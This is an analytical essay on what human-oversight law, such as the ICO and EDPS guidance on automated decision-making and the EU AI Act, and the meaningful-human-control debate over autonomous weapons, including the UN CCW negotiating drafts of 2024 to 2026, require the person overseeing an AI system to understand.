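# Meaningful human control and human-oversight law: what must the person in charge of an AI system understand?

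## What a legal duty to understand an AI system can ask for

A comprehension requirement is a rule that makes the lawful use of a system depend on what some person understands about it, or has the means to understand. Such rules appear in several fields. Campaigners and diplomats have demanded meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets conditions for human oversight of the systems that the Act regulates most strictly. Data protection law in Britain and the EU treats a decision about a person differently depending on whether another person took a real part in making it. All of these rest on the hope that a human will catch the machine's mistakes, which is hard for someone who cannot tell a good output from a bad one.

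A bank officer has a loan application on the screen. Software has given the applicant a risk score of 0.5 and recommends refusal, but the refusal letter goes out only if the officer presses "confirm". The applicant left the address field blank because the authorities keep her address secret for her protection. What does the officer have to know for the click to count as a human decision?

Draft guidance of March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a fairly full account of what a human reviewer should understand and be able to do. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* defines a decision as "solely" automated when no human has a meaningful part in it, and treats a bank's automatic refusal of an online credit application as serious enough to fall under the special rules for such decisions. To have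 a meaningful part, a bank officer should review the case while the outcome can still change, have the authority to change it, weigh the data behind it, and have the training to understand "the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The ICO expects this for every applicant, since spot checks leave some people with no review. If the officer's review falls short, the refusal counts as solely automated, and the bank may still make it if it meets extra conditions and gives the applicant certain safeguards.

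### Four objects of understanding

Logic, outputs, limitations and risks differ in kind, and an officer can know about some of them while knowing nothing of the rest. It helps to separate four things an officer can understand: the system, the particular output, the effects of acting on that output, and the officer's own tendency to defer to machines.

Understanding the system means knowing its capacities and limitations, including the conditions under which it fails. The officer might know, for example, that the model predicts missed payments, does badly with self-employed people, and treats a blank field as a warning sign. This knowledge goes out of date. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) publishes a self-assessment list for the EU institutions it supervises, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist includes revisiting the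 oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

An officer can know all of that and still not know what to make of this applicant's 0.5. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, uses the same figure as its example of abstract data, because without context a reader cannot see what the score is based on or how it compares with other scores. A good track record does not help much either. The ICO's *What is ADM?* points out that what is true of a large part of the population need not be true of one person in it. An officer who knows that one refusal in ten is a mistake still does not know whether this refusal is one of them.

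An officer can also understand a single output without understanding the model's limits, and this gap is easier to miss. If the screen lists the reasons for the refusal, with "no address history" at the top, she understands that output fairly well and may even think to ask about a protected address, but she has learnt nothing about where else the model goes wrong. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that explanation tools mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, which leaves users with false confidence.

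*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats knowing what one's own interventions will cause as part of what an overseer needs, alongside knowledge of the system. Someone reviewing a loan refusal, for example, would need to know whether it goes onto a file that other lenders read, and whether overriding it releases the money at once or only sends the case to a colleague. The Dutch authority gives the example of a manager who gets an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and sees immediately that the software has attached it to the wrong person. The manager understands the output but does not know how to correct it, having never had instructions for changing anything in the system.

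Finally, the officer may have to understand her own tendency to trust a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes two errors it causes, following a wrong recommendation and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls the opposite failing algorithmic aversion, where people trust a system less than its accuracy deserves.

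An officer can know the system, follow the reasons for the score and foresee the effects of a refusal, and still confirm the two-hundredth file because the first 199 looked fine. If she accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as automated in effect, even though a person confirmed the decision. Awareness of this automation bias is not much use alone, because someone who is merely wary of machines can't tell which refusals to doubt and may well overrule sound ones.

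An officer with all four kinds of knowledge might still achieve nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists knowledge, which it calls "epistemic access", as one of four conditions for effective oversight. The others are causal power (there is something the person can do to avert the harm), self-control (the person is able to do it) and fitting intentions (the person wants to). Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against what welfare recipients had reported. In the EDPS's account, it failed on intentions. Staff had the power and the understanding, at least in theory, to stop wrong debt notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Requiring staff to understand the system would probably have changed little.

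### Functional and mechanistic understanding

"Understand" is also ambiguous between functional and mechanistic understanding. Functional understanding means knowing how a thing behaves, when it fails and what using it will cause, without knowing its inner workings. Mechanistic understanding means knowing the inner workings that produce the behaviour. For example, the owner of an alarm clock has functional understanding when she knows that it will beep at seven because she set it for seven, and that it will stay silent if the battery is flat. A repairer who knows that it beeps when a circuit closes between the buzzer and the power source has mechanistic understanding.

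The distinction comes from psychology, where it is a little narrower. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, contrast explanations that appeal to functions and goals with explanations that appeal to parts and processes. A legal duty needs the wider sense, because an overseer who knows only what a system is for will not recognise when it stops doing it. People also confuse the two. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, note that someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want operating instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A statute that requires a person to "understand" a system is ambiguous in the same way, and the stakes are higher.

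The gap is small for some software. The Dutch Data Protection Authority distinguishes rule-based algorithms, which follow a decision tree or formula written by a person, from machine learning, in which a computer works out the link between input and output. If the bank's software is a page of rules, the officer can quickly gain both kinds of understanding by reading it. With a trained model, mechanistic understanding is difficult even for specialists. The research field of *mechanistic interpretability* analyses a model's internal mechanisms. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes it from explainability, which aims at explanations that ordinary people such as doctors and patients can follow.

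Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that functional understanding is not enough. A model can fit patterns in past data that will not hold in future data, and a record of accuracy does not reveal this. Such a record also does not help anyone assign blame for a harmful decision, which requires knowing why the model produced it. Páez also doubts that trying different inputs and watching the results amounts to real "what if" reasoning, since it supports only weak generalisations. For example, if developers trained the loan model in years of low interest rates, its success in those years is little evidence of how it will perform after rates have doubled.

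Yet an officer can know that such rates are new to the model without knowing anything about its internal workings, and that is a functional fact about when the system is likely to fail. The objection has more force against whoever chose the model and keeps it running. It also has force against everyone when a failure has never shown up in testing, because functional knowledge is limited to the observed behaviour it is based on. Páez himself does not expect a doctor or a parole officer to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, and he accepts simplified models that are not strictly true to the system as a route to understanding. The Dutch Data Protection Authority similarly asks for at least a general understanding of how the algorithm arrives at its results. It reasons that an assessor without this understanding would have to redo the whole evaluation to know how much weight to give the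 result.

### In the loop and on the loop

How much the officer needs to know depends partly on her role in the process. The usual term for that role, "human in the loop", has different meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to three fields: aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses help to train the model.

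Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the metaphor with a causal test. A human is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process runs by itself but they can stop it, alter it or override the result. The bank officer is a gate. If one setting were changed so that refusals went out at midnight unless she objected, she would become a switch, though her screen and files would be the same.

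An approver, whose consent is necessary before a proposal takes effect, can stop everything by withholding it, even with little understanding of the system, but a monitor who doesn't know enough to intervene lets everything through. The monitor also has to notice the bad case unprompted, among cases that mostly look normal, and so depends more on knowing the system's limits.

Baum and Laux do not count a person who must approve every decision, but does so without real judgement, as an overseer. They reserve that word for someone prepared and placed to monitor the system and step in, and argue that a well-prepared monitor may protect people better than a formal sign-off. The ICO's test, by contrast, requires a human in each individual decision. One person can hold both roles, and the bank officer may well be told to approve refusals and to watch for faults in the software. Baum and Laux think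 these roles conflict, because working inside a process makes people more familiar with it but somewhat less able to view it critically. In their example, a clinician who has spent years with an early-warning system in intensive care knows it intimately but comes to judge danger by its standards, which makes her a less independent check on it.

### Duties to build, to assign and to understand

A law can place this burden on different people. It can require the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, to build it so that others can understand it. It can require the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, to assign someone competent to oversee it. Or it can require that a person actually understand the system.

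The EU AI Act contains clear examples of the duties to build and to assign. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems to deployers so that overseers "are enabled" to understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations. An inspector could look for a breach in the product and its instructions, without interviewing overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly read the provision on automation bias as requiring the provider to make awareness of the bias possible. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For uses such as credit scoring, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page.

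The competence required may be more than one person has. The Dutch Data Protection Authority expects an assessor to be able to make the decision and to understand the algorithm, but it recognises that in fields like medicine nobody may be expert in both. In that case, it suggests a team in which those who make decisions about people work with colleagues who can evaluate the software.

A duty to actually understand the system is harder to write and enforce. The ICO comes close by asking reviewers to consider the relevant data in every case, but for the system itself it asks only that they have suitable training and qualifications. Training records cannot show what a reviewer understood when deciding the two-hundredth case. Some measures on the EDPS's checklist come closer to showing this, such as having operators occasionally decide cases without the software, or inserting artificial anomalies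 into the workflow and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond.

One of these duties can easily be met without the others. The bank can buy well-documented software and appoint a well-trained officer, who then clicks through her files without reading them. Another bank's officer may have learnt from years of complaints where a badly documented model fails, and understand it well although its provider did nothing to help. The following sections compare weapons rules, statutes, incidents and experiments by what a person has to understand, whether that understanding is functional or mechanistic, what position in the process the person holds, and whether anyone has to understand the system in fact. The answers affect whether a duty is satisfiable, meaning that the people under it could meet it in practice and not only on paper. A bank can appoint trained officers whatever software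 it buys, even if none of them could follow what the software does.

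## The first demands for meaningful human control, 2013 to 2018

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute over British policy on armed drones. In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. But in a doctrine note two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor was "only a small technical step" from one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought such an attack could be entirely legal if the controlling system had properly assessed the rules of war.

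The British non-governmental organisation Article 36, which works on weapons policy, pointed out the mismatch in *Killer Robots*, published on 23 April 2013. Its press release that day, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, also announced the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Article 36 considered the minister's promise inadequate because somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in that limited sense. It therefore asked for "meaningful" human control over each individual attack.

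It set three requirements. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why any particular object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting.

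A person with all this information would understand the particular output and the effects of acting on it. The list leaves out the weapon's own limits, but Article 36 covers them elsewhere in the paper, when discussing automatic systems that defend ships against missiles. It notes that the case for using those systems lawfully depends on an operator who understands how the sensors work and controls where and for how long they run.

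### Pressing a button is not enough

Three years later, the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote a briefing paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty through which states discuss autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Article 36 (2015) had already said more bluntly that control has to be more than pressing a button "when instructed by a computer".

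The premise about the button means that meaningful human control requires comprehension. The person at the button is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, because nothing happens until she presses it. Roff and Moyes say she lacks meaningful control because of what she doesn't know, even though she would have full control if only her position in the process mattered.

From there they list the things that strengthen human control over any technology. Only some of these are demands for knowledge.

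| Element | What it asks for | Is it a demand for knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable technology | The weapon behaves as expected within parameters that people understand | Indirectly: someone must know the parameters |
| Reliable technology | The weapon seldom fails, and fails without catastrophe when it does | No |
| Transparent technology | Operators can find out the system's goals, constraints and reasoning | It makes knowledge available |
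| Accurate information for the user | The user understands the outcome sought, the technology and the context | Yes |
| Timely action and intervention | A person starts the process while the information still holds, and something can interrupt it | Only in that the information must be current |
| Accountability to a certain standard | People answer for the results and know beforehand that they will | Yes, about their own position |

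Roff and Moyes see technology as a tool that turns a user's intention into an outcome in some setting, so the user must understand the technology, the outcome and the setting. They mostly mean a functional understanding. A commander weighs what she expects a weapon to do in a given place against the risk of unwanted results. Her forecast gets worse as the weapon becomes less predictable, the surroundings become more complex, and the weapon operates over a wider area and a longer time. Their demand for transparency goes a little further, since it would let an operator ask for the system's reasoning, but they don't specify how deep an answer she needs.

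Roff and Moyes are more definite about who must understand. The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol places duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that someone has to exercise judgement for each attack, at the lowest level where legal judgement applies. A general who approved the whole campaign cannot exercise that judgement from headquarters. They concede that the law does not specify how long an "attack" may last or how much ground it may cover. This matters because if a state could call a week-long search of a province a single attack, one briefing at the start would satisfy the duty.

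### Catapults, fighter pilots and a light bulb

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre draw on military practice to ask how much the user has to see. They imagine a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

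They compare this with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, everything on the display comes from sensors and processors, and after launch a computer steers the missile. Yet Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. The pilot can combine the signal with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation, and so judge whether the shot is lawful. From cases like this they derive three components:

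- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The comparison with older weapons was partly a reply to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group campaigning against autonomous weapons. In 2014 the group asked that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of calling off an attack. Horowitz and Scharre answer that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock once it is launched. At least 30 countries also have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a separate human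 decision for each one. People supervise these systems and decide when to switch them on.

This is a good argument against requiring full awareness, a standard hardly anyone in the history of war could have met. It is a weaker argument that the catapult crew's level of knowledge is enough. The crew may not know who is standing where the stone lands, but they know that it will land roughly where they aimed. Users of a weapon that selects its own targets may also not know what it will treat as a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, recall tests in which researchers got image-recognition systems to mistake turtles for rifles and school buses for ostriches. A commander could not foresee such errors by looking at the target area. Horowitz and Scharre rely on testing and training to close this gap in knowledge, so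 the control they describe depends on the quality of the tests.

They leave open what follows if the user knows too little. On one view, meaningful human control is only a way to help people obey the existing laws of war, so an ill-informed commander who hits only lawful targets has broken no additional rule. On the stricter view, it is a separate requirement, and a weapon that cannot meet it is illegal even if people could otherwise use it lawfully.

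### Tracking and tracing

These lists cover what a user should know but don't quite explain why knowledge is part of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, took an explanation from theories of moral responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper treats the weapon as part of such a process and adapts both conditions to it.

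"Tracking" means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. To define "responds", they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor to tell her whether children are at a target. The sensor passes the test only if it would report children if there were any and would report none if there were none. A good record does not prove that it passes. Their example is a program that had learnt to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed never to be wrong. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

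"Tracing" means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system appreciates both what it can do and their own responsibility for what it does. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash and still be responsible for it, because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a pilot who depends on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand that the system will allow the right action in an emergency, and the system's designers should make that check possible.

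A weapon can meet one of the two conditions and fail the other. Imagine a commander who has to stop rocket launchers moving along a valley road. She sends a munition that circles above the road, recognises launchers and dives on them, and she cannot recall it. Suppose that it can tell launchers from lorries in any light and breaks off when civilians are near. It passes tracking, because it would have spared any lorry. But the engineers believed they were building a training aid, and never considered that anyone would use it in combat. The commander knows only that it "works", and assumes that the manufacturer answers for whatever it hits. The strike fails tracing, even if it destroys two launchers and harms no one else, because nobody both understands what the munition can do and accepts responsibility for it.

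Now suppose that the munition is worse and the commander is better prepared. She has read the test reports and knows that it cannot distinguish a launcher from a flatbed lorry loaded with pipes. She accepts that she will answer for a mistake, and launches at three in the morning, when the road is normally empty. This meets the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. The munition would hit a pipe lorry if one came by, regardless of her reasons for sparing the driver, so tracking fails even on a night when no lorry comes.

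The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) would say that the better-prepared commander is in control. Wood illustrates his objection to tracking with an office thermostat. It can't detect that a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and needs a warmer room, but it is still under its owner's control, and if the owner forgets to turn it up, the failure is the owner's. Wood adds that international law does not require a weapon to respond to moral reasons. In his view, control comes from what people do before launch, which includes knowing the weapon's limits, choosing the time and place, and setting the parameters for targets. For example, someone whose anti-tank weapon may mistake bulldozers for tanks can keep it away from building sites.

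Wood seems right about the law, which imposes its duties on people. But without tracking, control depends almost entirely on what the user knows in advance. The commander can plan around pipe lorries because a tester discovered the problem, and she would have no reason to prefer three in the morning if nobody had. Wood requires that users be able to foresee reasonably well what a weapon will do, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Yet Wood also says that an opaque system's unpredictability does not in itself mean a lack of control, which is hard to reconcile with making foresight the test.

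### Different weapons, different levels of control

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, doubt that one formula can cover every weapon. In their view a human has three jobs: to stop malfunctions from harming civilians, to be someone whom a court can hold responsible, and to make sure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. How much control these jobs require depends on the weapon and on where an armed force uses it. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

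1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it.
5. A program attacks on the basis of goals that people set at the outset, with no further human part.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions through rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles in an orderly setting. Level 3 might be acceptable for a planned target whose status people have already decided, with the operator confirming that nothing has changed. The ability to learn, swarm or loiter in search of targets would be a reason for stricter control. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the limits on time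 and space were so tight that the choice of target could still be reliably traced to a person.

Their worry about level 5 also answers Wood. Israel's Harpy munition can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. A commander may know the weapon and the area thoroughly at launch, but four hours later the enemy may have moved a radar next to a school. Her knowledge was adequate at launch but is now out of date, and at level 5 nobody can intervene.

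Besides the levels, Amoroso and Tamburrini set conditions for what people must understand. The weapon should give its operators understandable information about how it processes data, and an explanation of why it proposes a target. Training should cover the weapon's established and likely limits. Covering likely limits is demanding because they include faults that testers suspect but have not demonstrated.

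Wood's distinction between extending one's will and offloading it suggests that the order of the levels can mislead. A person who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the targets, bystanders and restrictions beforehand, but someone who picks from a computer's list of targets can defer to the computer. Wood describes people who do so as "meat-robots pressing buttons". The person choosing at level 2 may therefore be in the same position as the person in the room with the light bulb. The scale measures who has the power to start or stop an attack. A high place on it guarantees very little about what that person understands, so the conditions on explanation and training have to ensure that understanding.

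### Can understanding be spread over many people?

Critics have complained from the start that the phrase is vague. Horowitz and Scharre feared it would become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, observed in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. In a later paper, Article 36 itself described the term as a placeholder. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some benefit in the ambiguity, which made the idea acceptable to governments with very different positions. UN negotiators have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

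Defining meaningful human control precisely can also cause problems. Wood argues that if control must be direct and cover each attack, the requirement becomes a "ban in disguise" that would outlaw anti-missile defences few people object to. But vagueness is more damaging to a duty to understand. Article 36 asks for "adequate" information and Roff and Moyes ask for "sufficient" predictability, and an inspector could not use either word to decide whether a particular commander knew enough. Horowitz and Scharre come closest to a usable measure because they tie the amount of knowledge to the task of judging whether the attack is lawful.

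Another criticism is that the debate focuses on one person at a console. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar of military technology, makes this argument in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. She divides the judgement among developers, who choose the training data and design the display; commanders, who decide where and for how long to use the weapon; and operators, who guide, watch and stop it. She thinks operators may have the least control, because they tire, defer to the machine and cannot keep up with its speed. Her criticism is fair to much public discussion, but less so to Roff and Moyes, who wanted control before, during and after the use of force, or to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who were writing for designers.

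If several people share the judgement, perhaps they can share the understanding too. Horowitz and Scharre say that no operator needs the complete picture, as long as each person is accountable for their own part. Trabucco observes that nobody expects commanders to know the physics of bullets. They do not need to write code either, because specialists can tell them what they need to know. But she insists that commanders thoroughly understand the risks of a particular system.

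The strike on the valley road shows where this works and where it fails. Suppose a developer knows the training images included almost no lorries carrying pipes. A tester knows the munition confuses pipes with launch tubes. An officer on the commander's staff knows a contractor is laying a water main in the valley and works at night. The operator sees a long vehicle on the screen. Anyone who knew all this would call off the strike, but none of them knows all of it. Everything each person knows could be accurate, and the munition would still hit the lorry.

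One person needs to know fairly little, however. The developer need not pass on what they know about the training data. But the same person, most obviously the commander, has to learn of both the tester's finding and the water main before launch. Roff and Moyes point in this direction when they place primary accountability on whoever most directly ties the parts of the system together. Mechanistic understanding can therefore be spread among many people, or be missing in places, without much harm, but whoever has a functional understanding of the weapon's limits must also know the place where it will be used.

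The German research institute GIGA is more pessimistic, arguing that because responsibility is divided among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers, no one understands or controls the system enough to bear legal guilt. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that often not even the developers can fully explain an output. But a tester can find out that pipes confuse the munition without being able to say why, so this problem is less serious than it sounds. GIGA's argument is much stronger where a weapon keeps changing after its legal review or has a fault that no test has revealed, because then no one has the missing knowledge, and adding more people to the chain does not supply it. Trabucco herself accepts that no testing programme can predict every outcome.

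It is harder to establish criminal responsibility from several people's partial contributions than to reach a careful decision from them. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that international criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. After a wrongful strike, the commander can plead that the error was bizarre and unforeseeable, while the engineers and reviewers can plead that their roles were limited. Horowitz and Scharre's answer, that each person is accountable for their own actions, works if a tester hid the relevant test result, but it helps little if the tester filed it properly and nobody was assigned to read it. A state that wants to rely on shared understanding would have to assign someone to read such results, and not deploy the weapon while that post is vacant.

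## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

States could settle by treaty who must understand an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it. They have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. In 2016 the convention's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 the group was to write "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

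It had to do this by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states could keep a sentence out of the text by rejecting it. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, therefore worked from a "rolling text" that he rewrote as delegations objected. In March 2026, ThePrint reported his view that the difficulty of agreeing even on non-binding elements showed how hard it was to make progress.

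### A duty to understand enters the draft

Article 36, the campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", reviewed an early version of the text in February 2025. *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* is mostly favourable but identifies two major gaps. One concerned weapons that target people. The other was the lack of a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects in the place where they use it. The draft already called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but a weapon can have all of these properties even if the person launching it knows nothing about it. Article 36 also wanted the chair to rewrite the rules on development to require developers to produce systems that users could understand.

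A version from the end of that year went some way to meet the complaint. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, has five parts called boxes, and four of its provisions bear on understanding:

- Box III.2 prohibits the use of LAWS if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires in the circumstances.
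- Under Box III.7B, states should ensure that those responsible for using the weapons can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by restricting the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
- Under Box IV.4, states should ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", by testing them and by giving guidance and training to operators and the chain of command.
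- Under Box V.3, states should provide understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions.

All of this concerns functional understanding. The draft covers the system and its effects well, and includes a separate request that states reduce automation bias. It has much less on individual outputs, such as why the weapon has selected a particular vehicle. The nearest provision on that is the one on interfaces.

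Box IV.4 also doesn't specify who must understand the weapon. The words "are understood by" introduce a list of methods rather than people. The training is for operators and commanders, so they are probably the people meant. But if a state's test engineers fully understood a weapon and its commanders did not, the state could still argue that it had followed the recommendation.

It would have been only a recommendation in any case. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January at which the chair said he had added the lines on testing and training to illustrate how states can ensure understanding. Some participants replied that these should be obligations. Some also noticed that the text no longer included language on predictability, traceability and reliability, which they thought the group had already agreed on.

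At the March session, the debate shifted to the word "control". The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report*, Vol. 14, No. 2). Many delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians. Some opponents of "control" argued that the term does not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard works, not whether its wording is old.

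The American phrase would have required a user to know much less. Control depends on a connection between what a person intends and what the weapon does, which requires some idea of how the weapon will behave. Good faith and care are qualities of the person alone, so a commander can judge carefully and in good faith while relying only on the seller's marketing material.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

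The four properties reappeared in the drafts in the summer. They are hard to trace because the chair repeatedly renumbered the paragraphs. The provision on understanding moved from Box IV.4 to paragraph 39, then to 40, then back to 39. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists two rolling texts, two draft reports and two sets of chair's suggestions for the 2026 sessions, in addition to the final report.

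| Version | Understanding the weapon | The four properties |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No clear duty on users | Included |
| 18 December 2025 | States should ensure that capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" | Left out |
| July and August 2026 | States should still ensure understanding | Back in; the August version drops the qualifier "adequately" and covers effects as well as functioning |
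| 3 September 2026 | States should ensure that the weapon "can be understood" | Included, with an explanation of what they mean here |
| Adopted on 4 September 2026 | "Can be understood" stays | Left out |

The group had no agreed definitions. Roughly, a munition is predictable if people can say beforehand what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it does that every time. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct the data and steps that led to a strike, and explainable if someone can give the reasons for the strike in terms people can understand.

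Delegates debated the four on 2 September 2026. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) come from automatic speech recognition and are not official records, so they are a better guide to what delegates argued than to their exact words.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four properties. Another paragraph of the draft required a person to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that nobody can determine this for a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable, and that the determination means little if the weapon behaves inconsistently. It said traceability and explainability become necessary later, when a state has to investigate a strike and hold someone accountable. Pakistan therefore saw the four properties as conditions for any human judgement about effects, and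 as a link between the rules on judgement and the rules on accountability.

This is convincing for predictability and reliability. The case for explainability is less direct, because an explanation of a strike comes too late for the person who ordered it, though it can help the next person who orders one. Italy pointed out that knowing how a system reaches an outcome helps developers and users to find its biases. If engineers learn that a munition recognises launchers partly by the length of their shadows, they can expect it to make errors at noon, when shadows are shortest, before anyone has tested it then. In this way, the engineers' mechanistic understanding can improve the commander's functional understanding.

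Russia objected that it did not know what the words meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two, because it was unclear what they would require of a weapon's designers. China wanted to delete every term except "reliable", to keep international rules from reaching too far into national affairs.

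In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon sitting, the British delegate explained that engineers generally call a system "traceable" when they can reconstruct the data and logic behind its outputs. The word does not usually refer to tracing a weapon back to the person responsible for it. Britain therefore preferred to speak only of explainability. The complaint about definitions had some merit, but better drafting could have fixed the problem. Ukraine thought that at least predictability and reliability were common sense, because any responsible user wants a weapon to have them.

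Another group of states accepted the properties but wanted them qualified. In August the chair had removed "adequately" because delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye said that without the word, the provision could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, even one that humans operate. France added that complete explainability may be neither possible nor necessary in weapons that use machine learning. Britain, Singapore and Israel also asked for a qualifier. Australia suggested measuring adequacy by whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement about using it lawfully. This was probably the best compromise available. Horowitz and Scharre had tied the user's knowledge to the same judgement in 2015.

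The chair kept all four words in his draft of 3 September and added an explanation of each, but they were removed within two days. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text leaves out all four, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Vagueness was probably not the only obstacle, since Russia had offered to define the terms and the chair had then tried to clarify them.

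### From "understood" to "can be understood"

The United States had a more basic objection to the paragraph on understanding. On 2 September its delegate said there should be no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, because IHL contains no such norm. The United States proposed replacing the chair's wording with a statement that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and can use it in compliance with the rules on attack. States would do this by testing the weapon's reliability.

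The draft that the chair circulated the next morning used the words "can be understood". He did not attribute the change to anyone. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he called it a small amendment and explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, but a state can ensure that understanding is possible.

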